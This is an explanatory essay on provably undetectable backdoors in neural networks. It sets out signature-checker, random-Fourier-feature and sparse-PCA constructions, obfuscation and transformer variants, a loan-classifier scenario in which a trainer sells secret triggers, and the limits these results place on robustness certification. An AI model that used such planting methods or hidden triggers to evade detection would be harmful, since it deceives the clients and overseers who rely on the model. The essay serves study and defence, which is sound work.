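# Worst-case cryptographic constructions and naturally trained neural networks

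## Backdoors, adversarial examples and computational hardness

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that a training procedure adjusts using examples. A backdoor is a change deliberately made to a network so that it misbehaves on inputs containing a secret trigger and behaves normally on all others. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, provided certain mathematical problems are hard. In their networks, and in those that other cryptographers have built since, someone planted the flaw and kept some information about it secret.

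Most networks are trained on ordinary data, and nobody tampers with the data, the randomness or the weights. Proofs about planted flaws may still matter for these naturally trained networks by limiting what any defence can achieve, since a defence that works on all networks would have to work on the planted ones too. Alternatively, the proofs may have no bearing on honest training, where no one holds a secret.

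### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns each input to a category, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "approve" or "deny" for a loan application. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each input number by a fixed weight, adds up the products, and outputs yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative. In the notation of the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), the output is sign(wᵀx), where x is the list of inputs and w the list of weights. A neural network stacks many such sums in layers and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. A network with many layers is called deep.

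Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples, and gradient descent computes how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. If raising a weight by 0.001 would raise the loss by 0.002, the gradient for that weight is 2, and with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent lowers the weight by 0.2. It updates all the weights at once and repeats the process many times.

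Networks produced by this process can be very accurate and still misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs that differ only slightly from ones the model classifies correctly, with the difference chosen to make the answer wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a linear classifier has them if its input has enough dimensions. Suppose a linear classifier takes 1,000 pixel values, every weight is either +1 or −1, and some image has a score of +6. Subtracting 0.01 from each pixel value whose weight is +1 and adding 0.01 to each whose weight is −1 lowers the score by 0.01 per pixel, or 10 in total. The score falls to −4 and the answer flips, although no pixel value has changed by more than 0.01.

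Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. The gap is wider for a photograph, which has hundreds of thousands of inputs or more, because the coordinated shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the random shift grows only with its square root.

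Goodfellow and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they allowed each pixel to change by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A "maxout" network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Adding random noise of that size during training barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9% for a larger network of the same kind.

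The linear explanation is probably incomplete, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the deep networks tested behaved less linearly along the line from an ordinary image to its adversarial version than along a random direction, the opposite of what a purely linear explanation predicts. The worked case shows how tiny changes can add up, but it doesn't establish why a particular deep network fails.

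### What a backdoor adds

A backdoor also lets a small change to an input flip a classifier's answer, but someone has planted it deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a backdoor key, and it sells loan applicants advice on how to change the last few digits of the amount they request so that the model approves the loan. Formally, their backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains a classifier and outputs it together with the key. The second takes any input and the key, and outputs a nearby input on which the classifier gives the opposite answer.

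Anybody might find and exploit a naturally occurring adversarial example, but producing a trigger in these constructions requires the secret key. The attacker's task also differs, because someone planting a backdoor can shape the model, while someone looking for an adversarial example has to take it as given. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) notes that adversarial examples can be thought of as triggers, except that the attacker has to find similar inputs rather than a model with similar outputs.

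The trigger for a language model might be a single odd word or a style of writing, rather than a small change to an image. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) calls the condition that decides whether an input counts as a trigger the "verifier". A defender can block the trigger if the verifier accepts only one fixed word. But when it accepts a whole style, the attacker can produce a new trigger for every one the defender blocks, so the defender has to work out the verifier itself.

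### Detection and indistinguishability

How hard a backdoor is to find depends on what the defender can see. Black-box access means being able to submit inputs and read the outputs. White-box access means having the full description of the model, including every weight. Both terms refer here to the defender's access, though writers on attacks often use them for the attacker's.

The difficulty of detecting a backdoor also depends on whether detection is static or happens at runtime. Static detection means determining whether a model contains a backdoor, while runtime detection means determining whether a newly arrived input is a trigger. Runtime detection can be easier, since an attacker has to supply a trigger to use the backdoor. Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* makes the same distinction, using the terms static and dynamic, and points out that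 a defender who spots a trigger as it arrives can compensate immediately, without having established that the model was backdoored.

The time a test takes also matters. Cryptographers count an algorithm as efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, and one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which no computer will finish. The definition concerns growth, so it's only a rough guide at any particular size. For example, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient but is too slow to use in practice.

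The exact meaning of "undetectable" comes from a game. A referee flips a fair coin and gives the tester a clean model on heads or a backdoored one on tails, and the tester must say which it is. Guessing wins half the time. Suppose a test answers "backdoored" for 53% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones. Its advantage is the difference between those two rates, 0.03, and it wins 51.5% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it would win about 5,150, three standard deviations above the average for guessing, which is clear evidence that it can detect some difference between clean and backdoored models.

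Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that eventually falls below 1/nᵏ for every positive integer k as n grows. For example, an advantage of 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, and at n = 100 it is about 10⁻³⁰, too small to detect in any feasible number of rounds. A backdoor is computationally undetectable when the distributions of backdoored and clean models are computationally indistinguishable. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so even an honest trainer could have produced many different models.

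Statistical indistinguishability is stronger than computational indistinguishability because the advantage must stay negligible for every test, no matter how long it runs. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions are only computationally undetectable, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction that meets the stronger standard.

*In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*, an article in Quanta Magazine, illustrates the difference between statistical and computational distinguishability with two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space. One is shaped like a fuzzy ball. The other looks nearly identical but consists of thin layers, like a stack of pancakes, that are visible from only one direction. The clouds are statistically distinguishable because a tester with unlimited time could check directions until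 the layers appeared. However, the number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the right one.

### Where the hardness comes from

Proofs of undetectability always rely on some problem that people believe is hard. The weakest assumption in common use is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert for a typical output. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes. Computing the product is fast, but as far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer can't recover the primes from it in any practical amount of time.

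Cryptographers can build a digital signature scheme from any one-way function. The signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a matching verification key. Anyone can use the verification key to check that a signature on a message is genuine, but nobody can forge one without the secret key, even after seeing signatures on many messages of their own choosing. This is useful to someone designing a backdoor because valid pairs of message and signature are easy to recognise, very rare among all possible inputs, and impossible for outsiders to produce.

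Learning With Errors, or LWE, is a more specific problem that looks much like machine learning. In a small example, the secret is two whole numbers, s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 5, and arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The sum 4s₁ + 7s₂ is 47, which leaves 13. Adding a small random error, say +1, gives 14, which is published with the coefficients 4 and 7. Many more equations are published in the same way, each with new coefficients and a new error. Without the errors, schoolbook elimination would recover the secret from two suitable equations. With them, elimination multiplies and adds up the errors until they swamp the answer, and no one knows an efficient method for hundreds of unknowns. Telling the published results from random numbers seems to be about as hard. Much of the difficulty comes from the wrap-around at 17, without which the problem would be ordinary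 linear regression. The pancakes come from a continuous version of LWE.

Confidence in LWE rests on the presumed hardness of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem, GapSVP, asks whether the shortest distance between two grid points is below a given length or larger than that length by some polynomial factor. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* (2024), the online edition of the 2005 paper in which Oded Regev introduced LWE, records the conjecture that no efficient classical algorithm can approximate this shortest distance to within any polynomial factor. Reductions show that an efficient solver for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for GapSVP on every lattice, including the hardest. Aggarwal and Jin (2026), in *Time vs Success Probability Tradeoff for SVP and BDD*, describe such reductions as central to lattice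 cryptography's guarantees but "notoriously lossy". Even if the lattice problems take exponential time, the classic reductions guarantee only that LWE takes at least subexponential time.

In November 2026 Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm that weakens some lattice hardness assumptions. It solves certain problems on module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes cryptography more efficient, in quasi-polynomial time (roughly n raised to the power log n, which is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential). Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the speed-up appears only at extremely large sizes, well beyond those in deployed standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better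 attack on lattices without the extra structure, and that some of its other results strengthened their theoretical foundations. The lattice assumption in Goldwasser and colleagues' work concerns arbitrary lattices, so it still stands.

### Learning as a mathematical problem

Whether a defender can reconstruct a hidden rule depends partly on whether the rule can be learned from examples. Theorists use a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning to study this. The learner sees random inputs with their correct labels and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule that errs on at most a fraction ε of new inputs. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, for instance, the learner must reach at least 99% accuracy in at least 95% of attempts. It must do this for every target rule in a given class and for every distribution of inputs. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if an efficient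 algorithm can meet this standard.

The number of examples required depends on how flexible the class is, which the VC dimension measures. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, rules on a line that answer yes above some threshold and no below it have a VC dimension of 1. They shatter any single point but no pair, because no threshold gives yes to the lower point and no to the higher one. Linear classifiers with 1,000 inputs, like the one in the worked example, have a VC dimension of 1,000. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, a learner needs as many examples as the VC dimension divided by ε, or about 100,000 for these classifiers at an error of 1%.

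A learner can have enough examples to identify a rule but not enough time to find it. Suppose each yes-or-no rule in a class depends on a secret list of 500 numbers between 0 and 4,095. There are at most 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ such rules, so their VC dimension is at most 6,000, and a learner with time to try them all could learn the right one to within 1% error from around half a million examples. If finding the list amounts to solving a problem like learning with errors (LWE), no known efficient algorithm can do it, however many examples it has.

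## How a provably undetectable backdoor is planted

A backdoor can only be undetectable relative to an honest way of producing a model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore start from an ordinary training algorithm and require the planter's classifiers to be computationally indistinguishable from its output on every distribution of data. They don't need a separate condition for accuracy, because measuring a model's error on fresh data is an efficient test. The backdoored model must therefore be about as accurate as the honest one, and ordinary inputs must almost never happen to be triggers.

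Adding a signature checker to a finished classifier plants a backdoor that testers can't detect from the model's outputs alone. Altering the random numbers at the start of training can plant one that testers can't detect even if they see every weight, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed this only for two simple networks, each with a single hidden layer of random weights.

### Adding a signature checker to a finished classifier

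A simplified version without cryptography shows the mechanism. The planter divides the input's coordinates into n groups and picks a secret list of n bits, one per group. A small circuit beside the classifier checks whether each group contains an odd or even number of non-negative values. If all n results match the secret list, the circuit overrides the classifier and uses the sign of one designated coordinate to determine the answer. Otherwise, the classifier's answer is unchanged. For any particular input, the chance of matching a random list is 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible. But someone who knows the list can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number per group, so they can control the answer by changing at most n + 1 coordinates.

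Anyone who reads the weights of this network finds the secret list, though, and anyone who collects enough triggers can work it out. A digital signature scheme solves both problems, because the circuit then needs only the public verification key. The input now consists of a long part w, a single bit y and an n-bit string σ. If h is the original classifier, with answers +1 and −1, the backdoored one is:

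h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Its holder chooses the answer bit y, signs w and y together, and writes y and the signature into the input, which again changes at most n + 1 coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, every training procedure can be given a backdoor of this kind that no efficient tester with black-box access can detect.

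The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so anyone who found such an input without the signing key would have forged a signature. A tester with black-box access therefore gets the same answers from both models, except with negligible probability.

Reading the weights doesn't make it any easier to find an input where the models differ, since the weights contain only the verification key. But they do reveal the checker. An honest training run would be very unlikely to produce a signature-verification circuit alongside the classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise it in their general construction. They also describe a version using lattice-based signatures, in which the checker needs only four layers of threshold and sine units. They suggest that this version looks more like a naturally trained network, but they couldn't prove it. So a defender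 with the weights may be able to tell that a model has a backdoor without being able to find an input that triggers it.

The signature scheme also makes the backdoor non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggers doesn't help anyone make new ones. The definition compares an outsider who has only the model with a customer who can also buy triggers for any inputs, because the original classifier may have ordinary adversarial examples that anyone can find. The backdoor is non-replicable if the customer is at most negligibly better than the outsider at finding a pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently, not counting pairs that use a purchased trigger.

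To prove this, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the outsider can imitate the customer. The outsider generates a fresh pair of keys, puts the new verification key into the model, and uses the new signing key to make all the triggers that the customer would have bought. The outsider then runs the customer's method on this altered model to get an adversarial example. The example can't depend on a new valid signature, because the customer's method can't forge one, so it must exploit the underlying classifier and will work on the original model too. In the bank example from the previous section, a loan applicant who has bought altered applications from the company can't use them to start a rival business.

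The planter needs control of the model at some point before delivery, but doesn't need the training data or any influence over training. Most versions of the checker survive further gradient descent. To fit the signature, the input must have more than n + 1 coordinates, and n + 1 of them must be able to change without attracting attention.

### Altering only the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights, the weights must look like those of an honestly trained network. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for random Fourier features, a learning method that Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m cosine units. Given an input x, unit i outputs cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)), where ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the entries of x. The entries of gᵢ are independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and bᵢ is a random number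 between 0 and 1. Training leaves gᵢ and bᵢ fixed and chooses only the output weights wᵢ. The network's answer is the sign of the weighted sum of the units' outputs.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer picks a secret vector ω and samples the gᵢ from a different distribution, in which ⟨gᵢ, ω⟩ is always very close to a half-integer such as 3.5 or −0.5. The trainer does the rest of the training honestly on the given data. Adding ω to any input then flips the answer. Suppose ⟨g, x⟩ + b is 0.1 for some unit, which therefore outputs cos(0.2π), or about 0.81. If ⟨g, ω⟩ is 3.5, adding ω to the input raises 0.1 to 3.6, and the output becomes cos(7.2π), or about −0.81. The three whole turns make no difference, and the extra half turn reverses the sign. The same happens in every unit, so the sum changes sign.

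These planted vectors form the stack of pancakes from the previous section. Only the direction ω reveals the layers, which lie at the half-integers.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem covers every data distribution and every whole number c. With d inputs, the trigger changes at most d^(1/c) of them and moves the input a distance of 2d^(1/(2c)). For a million inputs and c = 3, that means 100 changed coordinates and a distance of 20. No efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data, provided that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve at least one of two lattice problems, GapSVP and SIVP. SIVP is the problem of finding a full set of short independent lattice vectors. The theorem also requires that the weighted sum not come too close to zero on valid inputs, because the half-integers are only approximate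 and a tiny sum might not flip.

The link to lattices is continuous LWE, which replaces the whole numbers of ordinary LWE with real numbers. Each sample consists of a vector y of standard normal entries and a number z between 0 and 1. Either z is uniformly random, or it's the fractional part of γ⟨y, s⟩ plus a small random error, where s is a secret direction and γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d. In 2021 Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang proved that telling the two cases apart is as hard as the lattice problems in the worst case. In the second case, keeping only the samples whose z is close to ½ leaves vectors y that lie in the required layers.

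Given that result, the rest of the proof is a simple reduction. Suppose an efficient test could recognise backdoored networks. Someone with a set of vectors, either all honest or all planted, could use them as the hidden layer, train the output weights in the usual way, and run the test on the finished network. The test would show which kind of vectors they had, which would break continuous LWE. This argument works for any efficient method of training the output weights, including methods designed for certified robustness to adversarial examples.

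To make ω affect only a few coordinates, Goldwasser and colleagues build the pancakes in a space of d^(1/c) dimensions, scatter those coordinates at random among the d inputs, and fill the remaining positions with numbers drawn from a normal distribution. With a million inputs and 100 changed coordinates, the proof therefore relies on a continuous LWE problem in only 100 dimensions. The theorem is asymptotic, so it still holds, but the lower dimension matters for the security of any network of a fixed size.

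Here the planter needs to control only the random number generator. Even if the provider proves cryptographically that it ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, the model could still contain the backdoor unless the client also verifies the randomness. But this backdoor is easy to replicate. Anyone who has one input and its triggered version can subtract the original from the triggered version to get ω, then use ω to flip the answer on any input.

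The construction is also easy to implement. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes doing so in ordinary Python with standard numerical libraries. The resulting models passed black-box and white-box indistinguishability checks over a range of sparsity levels, and the gap between clean and backdoored models didn't widen as the trigger became sparser. These checks don't prove that no efficient test could detect the backdoor, and its undetectability still depends on the conjectured hardness of continuous LWE.

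### How much the key is worth

Undetectability doesn't guarantee that the key gives its holder an advantage. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa define a backdoor's strength by comparing the adversarial examples that the key provides with the best ones that an efficient algorithm could find without it. A strength above 1 means the key gives an advantage. They remark that the continuous LWE backdoor has a strength below 1, so anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn and don't include a proof.

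A rough calculation makes the remark plausible. For honest random vectors, the correlation between a cosine unit's outputs at two inputs a distance r apart is exp(−2π²r²), which is about three in a billion at r = 1. Moving an input by 1 in almost any direction, including along a single coordinate, therefore makes the units' outputs nearly uncorrelated with their previous values. Unless the new point is near a training example, the network's answer there is close to a coin flip. Someone without the key could probably find a direction that changes the answer by trying a few at random. Using the key, by contrast, moves the input by at least 2, and by 20 in the example with a million inputs.

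This also undercuts Goldwasser and colleagues' claim that their triggers are far smaller than natural adversarial examples, which they put at a distance of about √d. High-dimensional geometry makes an adversarial example likely to exist within √d of a random input, but much closer ones may be easy to find.

The proof of indistinguishability is unaffected, and the key is still convenient because its holder can flip the output on every input with a single fixed vector and no access to the model. But a client who receives such a network is exposed to adversarial examples whether or not it contains the backdoor. In the signature construction, by contrast, if the original classifier has no adversarial examples, the backdoored one has them everywhere and only the key holder can find them.

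### Random ReLU networks and sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues' other white-box construction uses ReLU units instead of cosines and relies on a different hardness assumption. Each hidden unit outputs ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩), and the network classifies x as positive if the average of these outputs exceeds a threshold τ, which is the only number that training sets.

An honest trainer samples the weight vectors gᵢ from N(0, I), the distribution in which all coordinates are independent and have variance 1. The planter samples them from N(0, I + θννᵀ) instead, where ν is a secret direction of length 1 with only k non-zero coordinates. The variance is then 1 + θ along ν and 1 in every perpendicular direction. The trigger adds λν to the input, for some number λ.

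If ⟨g, x⟩ has standard deviation s, the average ReLU output is s/√(2π). For an ordinary input of length 1, s is about 1 and the average is about 0.40. If θ = 1, λ = 3 and the input is perpendicular to ν, the trigger raises s to √(1 + 9 × 2), or about 4.36, and the average to about 1.74, which is above the threshold. The backdoor can only turn a no into a yes.

Adding the same vector to an input of a clean network would also raise the average, to 1.26, because it makes the input longer. Anyone can turn a no into a yes here by scaling up the input. The trigger affects few coordinates, but it is always longer than the original input, because Goldwasser and colleagues require λ to be greater than 1/θ and define θ to be at most 1. They present the construction to show that their method extends beyond cosines, say that they made no effort to optimise it, and only sketch the proof.

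The more lasting contribution is the choice of hard problem, which is sparse principal component analysis (PCA) detection. The task is to decide whether a set of samples came from N(0, I) or from N(0, I + θννᵀ), where ν is unknown and sparse. A tester who reads the network's weights faces the same question. Ordinary PCA, which finds the directions in which data vary the most, doesn't answer it. When there are as many samples as dimensions, chance alone produces a direction in which the measured variance is close to 4, so a planted direction with a variance of at most 2 doesn't stand out. A tester with unlimited time could examine every set of k coordinates where ν might be nonzero, but for k = 1,000 and a million dimensions the number of sets has more than 3,400 digits.

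The evidence that no efficient method exists comes from another problem, planted clique. Suppose that in a population of n people, any two are friends with probability ½. A clique is a group whose members are all friends. In a population of a million, the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40 members. Someone may then have picked 500 people at random and made them all friends. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this has happened when the planted clique is much smaller than √n, which is 1,000 here. Reductions show that an efficient method for sparse PCA detection, in suitable parameter ranges, would also solve planted clique. Unlike the lattice assumption, the planted clique assumption is directly about typical random instances, with no guarantee linking them to the hardest cases.

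Goldwasser and colleagues allow k to be any power of d up to √d and require only that θ be bounded. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same problem to hide backdoors in deeper, pretrained classifiers, but with a tighter condition on θ. For t samples, it requires θ to be much smaller than k√(log d / t).

A simple test shows why a condition like this is necessary. With a million dimensions, a million weight vectors, θ = 1 and k = 100, a tester can measure the variance of each coordinate separately. If ν spreads evenly over its 100 coordinates, each of them has a variance of 1.01, while the others have a variance of 1. Each measurement has a random error of about 0.0014, so the secret coordinates stand out by seven standard deviations and the tester can read off the key. With k = 1,000, the excess is only 0.001, which is smaller than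 the random error. The planter could keep k = 100 by reducing θ to 0.1, but since λ must exceed 1/θ, the trigger would then be more than ten times as long as the input.

Even in the hard range, sparse PCA gives a weaker guarantee than continuous LWE. Choudhary and colleagues assume that every efficient test's advantage shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows, but not that it becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. They are right not to assume more, because summing the squares of all the weights already gives a small advantage. With a million dimensions, a million weight vectors and θ = 0.1, the planted direction raises the expected total by 100,000, while the total varies randomly by about 1.4 million. This gives an advantage of about 0.03, which falls only in proportion to θ as the network grows. Such a small advantage would rarely help a defender who has only one model to judge,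 but it means that the ReLU backdoor can't meet the strict definition of undetectability that Goldwasser and colleagues set for it.

As with the cosine network, the planter has to control only the random numbers in the hidden layer. Neither proof applies if that layer is then trained, as it normally is in deep learning. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoors could survive that training.

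### Obfuscated networks and transformers

The signature checker would work in any network if the planter could hide it from someone reading the weights. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues hide it with indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites programs so that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their rewritten versions apart. The backdoor is undetectable even with full access to the weights, but only if honest trainers also obfuscate their networks, which nobody does in ordinary practice.

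Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic circuits directly into the weights of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa class this with the empirical work on backdoors, none of which, to their knowledge, includes a proof of undetectability.

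## What worst-case hardness tells an attacker and a defender

The planted networks in the previous section are provably hard to defend, given certain assumptions. Whether other networks are hard to defend depends on exactly which networks a claim of hardness covers. Take a robustness check as an example. A defender receives a network and an input, and must either produce a nearby input that the network classifies differently or correctly report that none exists. Someone who calls this task hard could mean any of these claims, where D is an efficient defence and f is a network:

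- Claim A: for every D, there is some f on which D fails.
- Claim B: there is a distribution of networks, which someone can efficiently sample, such that every D fails on almost every f drawn from it.
- Claim C: every D fails on almost every f that ordinary training produces.

Claim A is worst-case hardness, and the network that defeats a defence can be different for each defence. No single network could defeat every defence, because for any network and input there is a short program that has the right answer stored in it, even if nobody knows which program. A claim about all defences at once must therefore be about a distribution of networks, as B and C are.

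Goldwasser and colleagues' signature checker establishes claim B if one-way functions exist. Adding the checker to a classifier that has no adversarial examples gives every input an adversarial example that only the key holder can find, so an efficient defence has only a negligible probability of success.

Claim A alone wouldn't establish claim B. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, which he called Heuristica, where some problems with easily checked solutions are hard in the worst case but all such problems are easy on average. In Heuristica every efficient defence fails on some networks, but nobody can generate networks on which it fails regularly.

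Claim B also does not establish claim C. Suppose one training run in a million yields a network that no efficient defence can handle, and the rest are easy. A defence that fails on all the hard networks still succeeds 99.9999% of the time. A defender who checks 10,000 networks has about a 1% chance of meeting a hard one. An attacker who could recognise the hard networks would find one after about a million training runs, but nobody selects for them in ordinary training.

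### How hardness could carry over to trained networks

The hardness of planted networks carries over to trained networks if the two have nearly the same distribution. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest advantage that any test, however slow, can have in telling them apart. If a defence fails on a fraction p of planted networks, and the distance between the planted and trained distributions is t, the defence must fail on at least p − t of the trained networks. Otherwise, checking whether the defence fails would distinguish the distributions with an advantage greater than t. With p = 0.99 and t = 0.1, the defence fails on at least 89% of trained networks. In the one-in-a-million example, a planted distribution consisting only of hard networks would be at a distance of at least 0.999999 from the trained one, so the bound would guarantee almost nothing.

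If the distributions of planted and trained networks partly overlap, a defence's failure rate on planted networks can still give a lower bound on its failure rate on trained ones. For example, if one training run in a hundred amounted to a draw from the planted distribution, a defence that failed on 99% of planted networks would fail on at least 0.99% of trained ones.

With Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's statistically undetectable backdoors, the statistical distance between planted networks and the clean networks they are compared with is negligible. The clean networks must therefore have the same kinds of adversarial examples as the planted ones, although nobody holds a key to them. Whether this applies to naturally trained networks depends on how closely they resemble these clean networks.

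Most of the other constructions offer only computational indistinguishability, which carries over less to honest networks. Suppose a certifier, a program that reads a network and marks it "robust" or "not certified", wrongly marks only 1% of backdoored networks as robust. If honest networks are computationally indistinguishable from backdoored ones, the certifier must also mark only about 1% of honest networks as robust, because a higher rate would make it a test for backdoors. It therefore refuses to certify about 99% of honest networks, even if all of them are robust. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues present their results as an obstacle to certifying robustness.

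This obstacle applies to every training procedure when the certifier has only black-box access, because the signature checker works with all of them. The proofs cover far fewer networks when the certifier can read the weights. The obstacle also applies only if the defender needs to be right about backdoored networks. A defender who knows that nobody has tampered with a model can use a certifier that is accurate on untampered models, even if it would be badly wrong about backdoored ones.

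### The argument that the theorems are irrelevant

A sceptic could argue that the theorems don't matter for honest training, as follows:

1. A planted flaw needs a planter.
2. Ordinary training has no planter.
3. The theorems about planted flaws therefore don't cover naturally trained networks.
4. Defenders should therefore expect to find good defences for those networks.

The first premise is true of all the constructions, because each hardness proof depends on a secret that the defender doesn't know. The second premise is true by definition, although one could still ask whether training itself might do what the planter does.

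The third step follows if we read the theorems as claims about which networks contain flaws. They show that a certain distribution is hard, but not that trained networks come from it. The sceptic is right that going straight from "planted networks defeat every efficient defence" to "trained networks do too" skips a step. The one-in-a-million network shows how large the gap between the two claims could be.

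The fourth step fails, because lacking a proof that a task is hard doesn't give anyone an algorithm for doing it. Some tasks appear to be hard even though nobody has planted anything. One example is the network of random friendships among a million people from the previous section, without the planted clique. Its largest clique has about 33 members. A greedy method, which goes through the population and adds each person who is friends with everyone chosen so far, finds a clique of about 20. As the population grows, the largest clique approaches twice the size of the one the greedy method finds. In 1976 Richard Karp asked for an efficient method that would beat the greedy one by some fixed percentage, and nobody has found one.

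No one planted the adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues found in digit classifiers, but training against them reduced the errors without eliminating them. Defence therefore isn't necessarily easy when no one has planted a weakness, though a better defence may exist.

A defender would need another premise to reach the sceptic's conclusion, such as that natural networks share some structure that a particular defence can exploit. Experiments could support that premise for a given defence and kind of network. The theorems imply that such a defence must rely on some property that planted networks lack.

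### Verification is NP-complete, but attacks still work

Worst-case hardness also affects defenders who never encounter a planted network. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is easy to check and an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every other problem with easily checked solutions. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

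3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a set, with clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". A small network can encode this problem. Each input ranges from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and each clause has its own unit. The unit for the clause above computes ReLU(b − a − c). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is violated (a = 0, b = 1, c = 0) and 0 otherwise. Fractional inputs can make every clause unit output 0 even when no true/false assignment satisfies all the clauses, so for each input x the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The sum of all these terms is 0 exactly when the input is an assignment that satisfies every clause.

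Now let the network answer yes if the sum is 0 and no if it is positive. It answers no when every input is ½. The inputs between 0 and 1 are exactly those within ½ of this midpoint in every coordinate, so the midpoint has an adversarial example within that distance if and only if the formula has a solution. An efficient robustness check that worked on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT efficiently. If P ≠ NP, claim A follows. But this argument constructs its hard networks from hard formulas, without any training.

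In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial and doesn't apply to NP problems in general. The algorithm probably won't help with practical verification either. Lance Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of it will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind today's practical 3-SAT solvers. Those solvers take exponential time on some formulas but quickly solve many large ones that arise in industry.

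Network verification shows a similar gap between the worst case and ordinary cases. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Once a verifier has fixed the state of every unit, the network is linear and the remaining problem is easy. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how the Reluplex algorithm avoids trying them all. It ignores the ReLU constraints at first, solves the linear part, and uses the resulting bounds to show that many units can only be in one state. It then splits the problem into active and inactive cases only for units that remain undecided. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that in many cases no splitting is necessary.

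Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system made up of 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. They proved that no small change to certain inputs could alter the network's advice. But the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) described Reluplex as very slow and limited to networks with several hundred nodes. Later verifiers can handle larger networks, but verification is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, each of them must still sometimes take too long or give up.

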